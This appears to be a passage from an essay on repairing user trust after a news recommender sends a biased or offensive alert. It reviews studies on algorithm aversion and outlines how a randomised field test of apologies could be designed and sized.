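A company can hire diverse labellers and still release a biased recommender. Users are unlikely to spot the bias by looking at the training data, since most participants in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* did not notice when training photos were skewed. For a news app, figures on exposure share and errors for each group would be better evidence than a description of its labellers, particularly if an outsider had checked the figures.

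These experiments also disclosed the data before participants saw any bias, so they tested whether openness protects trust, not whether a company could repair trust by publishing the same information after an insult.

*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was small, at 0.23 standard deviations. Changing the context in which people used the algorithm had a larger effect, at 0.55.

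The interventions Capogrosso and colleagues consider promising include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and presenting the task as more objective. These might persuade someone to use a good forecasting model, but they would be poor responses to an insult. A Black reader who has just received a slur would not be reassured to learn that 90% of users like their alerts, and calling the alerts objective would deny that the company had made any choices. Even if such a message worked, people would rely more on a recommender that had not improved.

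### What a field test of repair would need to measure

A platform that has sent an offensive alert knows who received it, so it could randomly assign the recipients to different responses. It could compare two reasonable apologies, or contact some people a few days before others. Refusing some people an apology would be hard to defend, and sending an offensive alert just to run the experiment would be unethical. To estimate how much the alert had reduced trust, the platform would also need a comparison group of similar users who received an ordinary alert that day.

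The test would have to be large. Suppose 5% of recipients turn off alerts within a month after a basic apology, and a better one would reduce this to 4%. The platform would need about 6,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only a tenth of recipients belonged to the insulted minority, the platform would need about 67,000 recipients per group to detect the same difference among them. An alert sent to 10,000 people would reach too few for a useful test, but several platforms could combine their results.

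Visits, uninstalls and muted alerts would show whether people came back. The platform would also have to survey users who stayed and users who left, and ask about the feature and the company separately. *Attributional Ambiguity in AI-Mediated Harm*, a study of reactions to harms such as AI-generated discrimination, likewise treats forgiveness of the company and demand for regulation as separate outcomes.

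Public apologies are harder to test, because users in every test group may read about them in the news. The platform could still randomise what it does for each user, such as switching off the feature by default or offering a choice. It would need to follow these users for months, ideally until the recommender made another mistake. If those who had accepted the apology then left faster than the others, the apology would only have delayed their departure.
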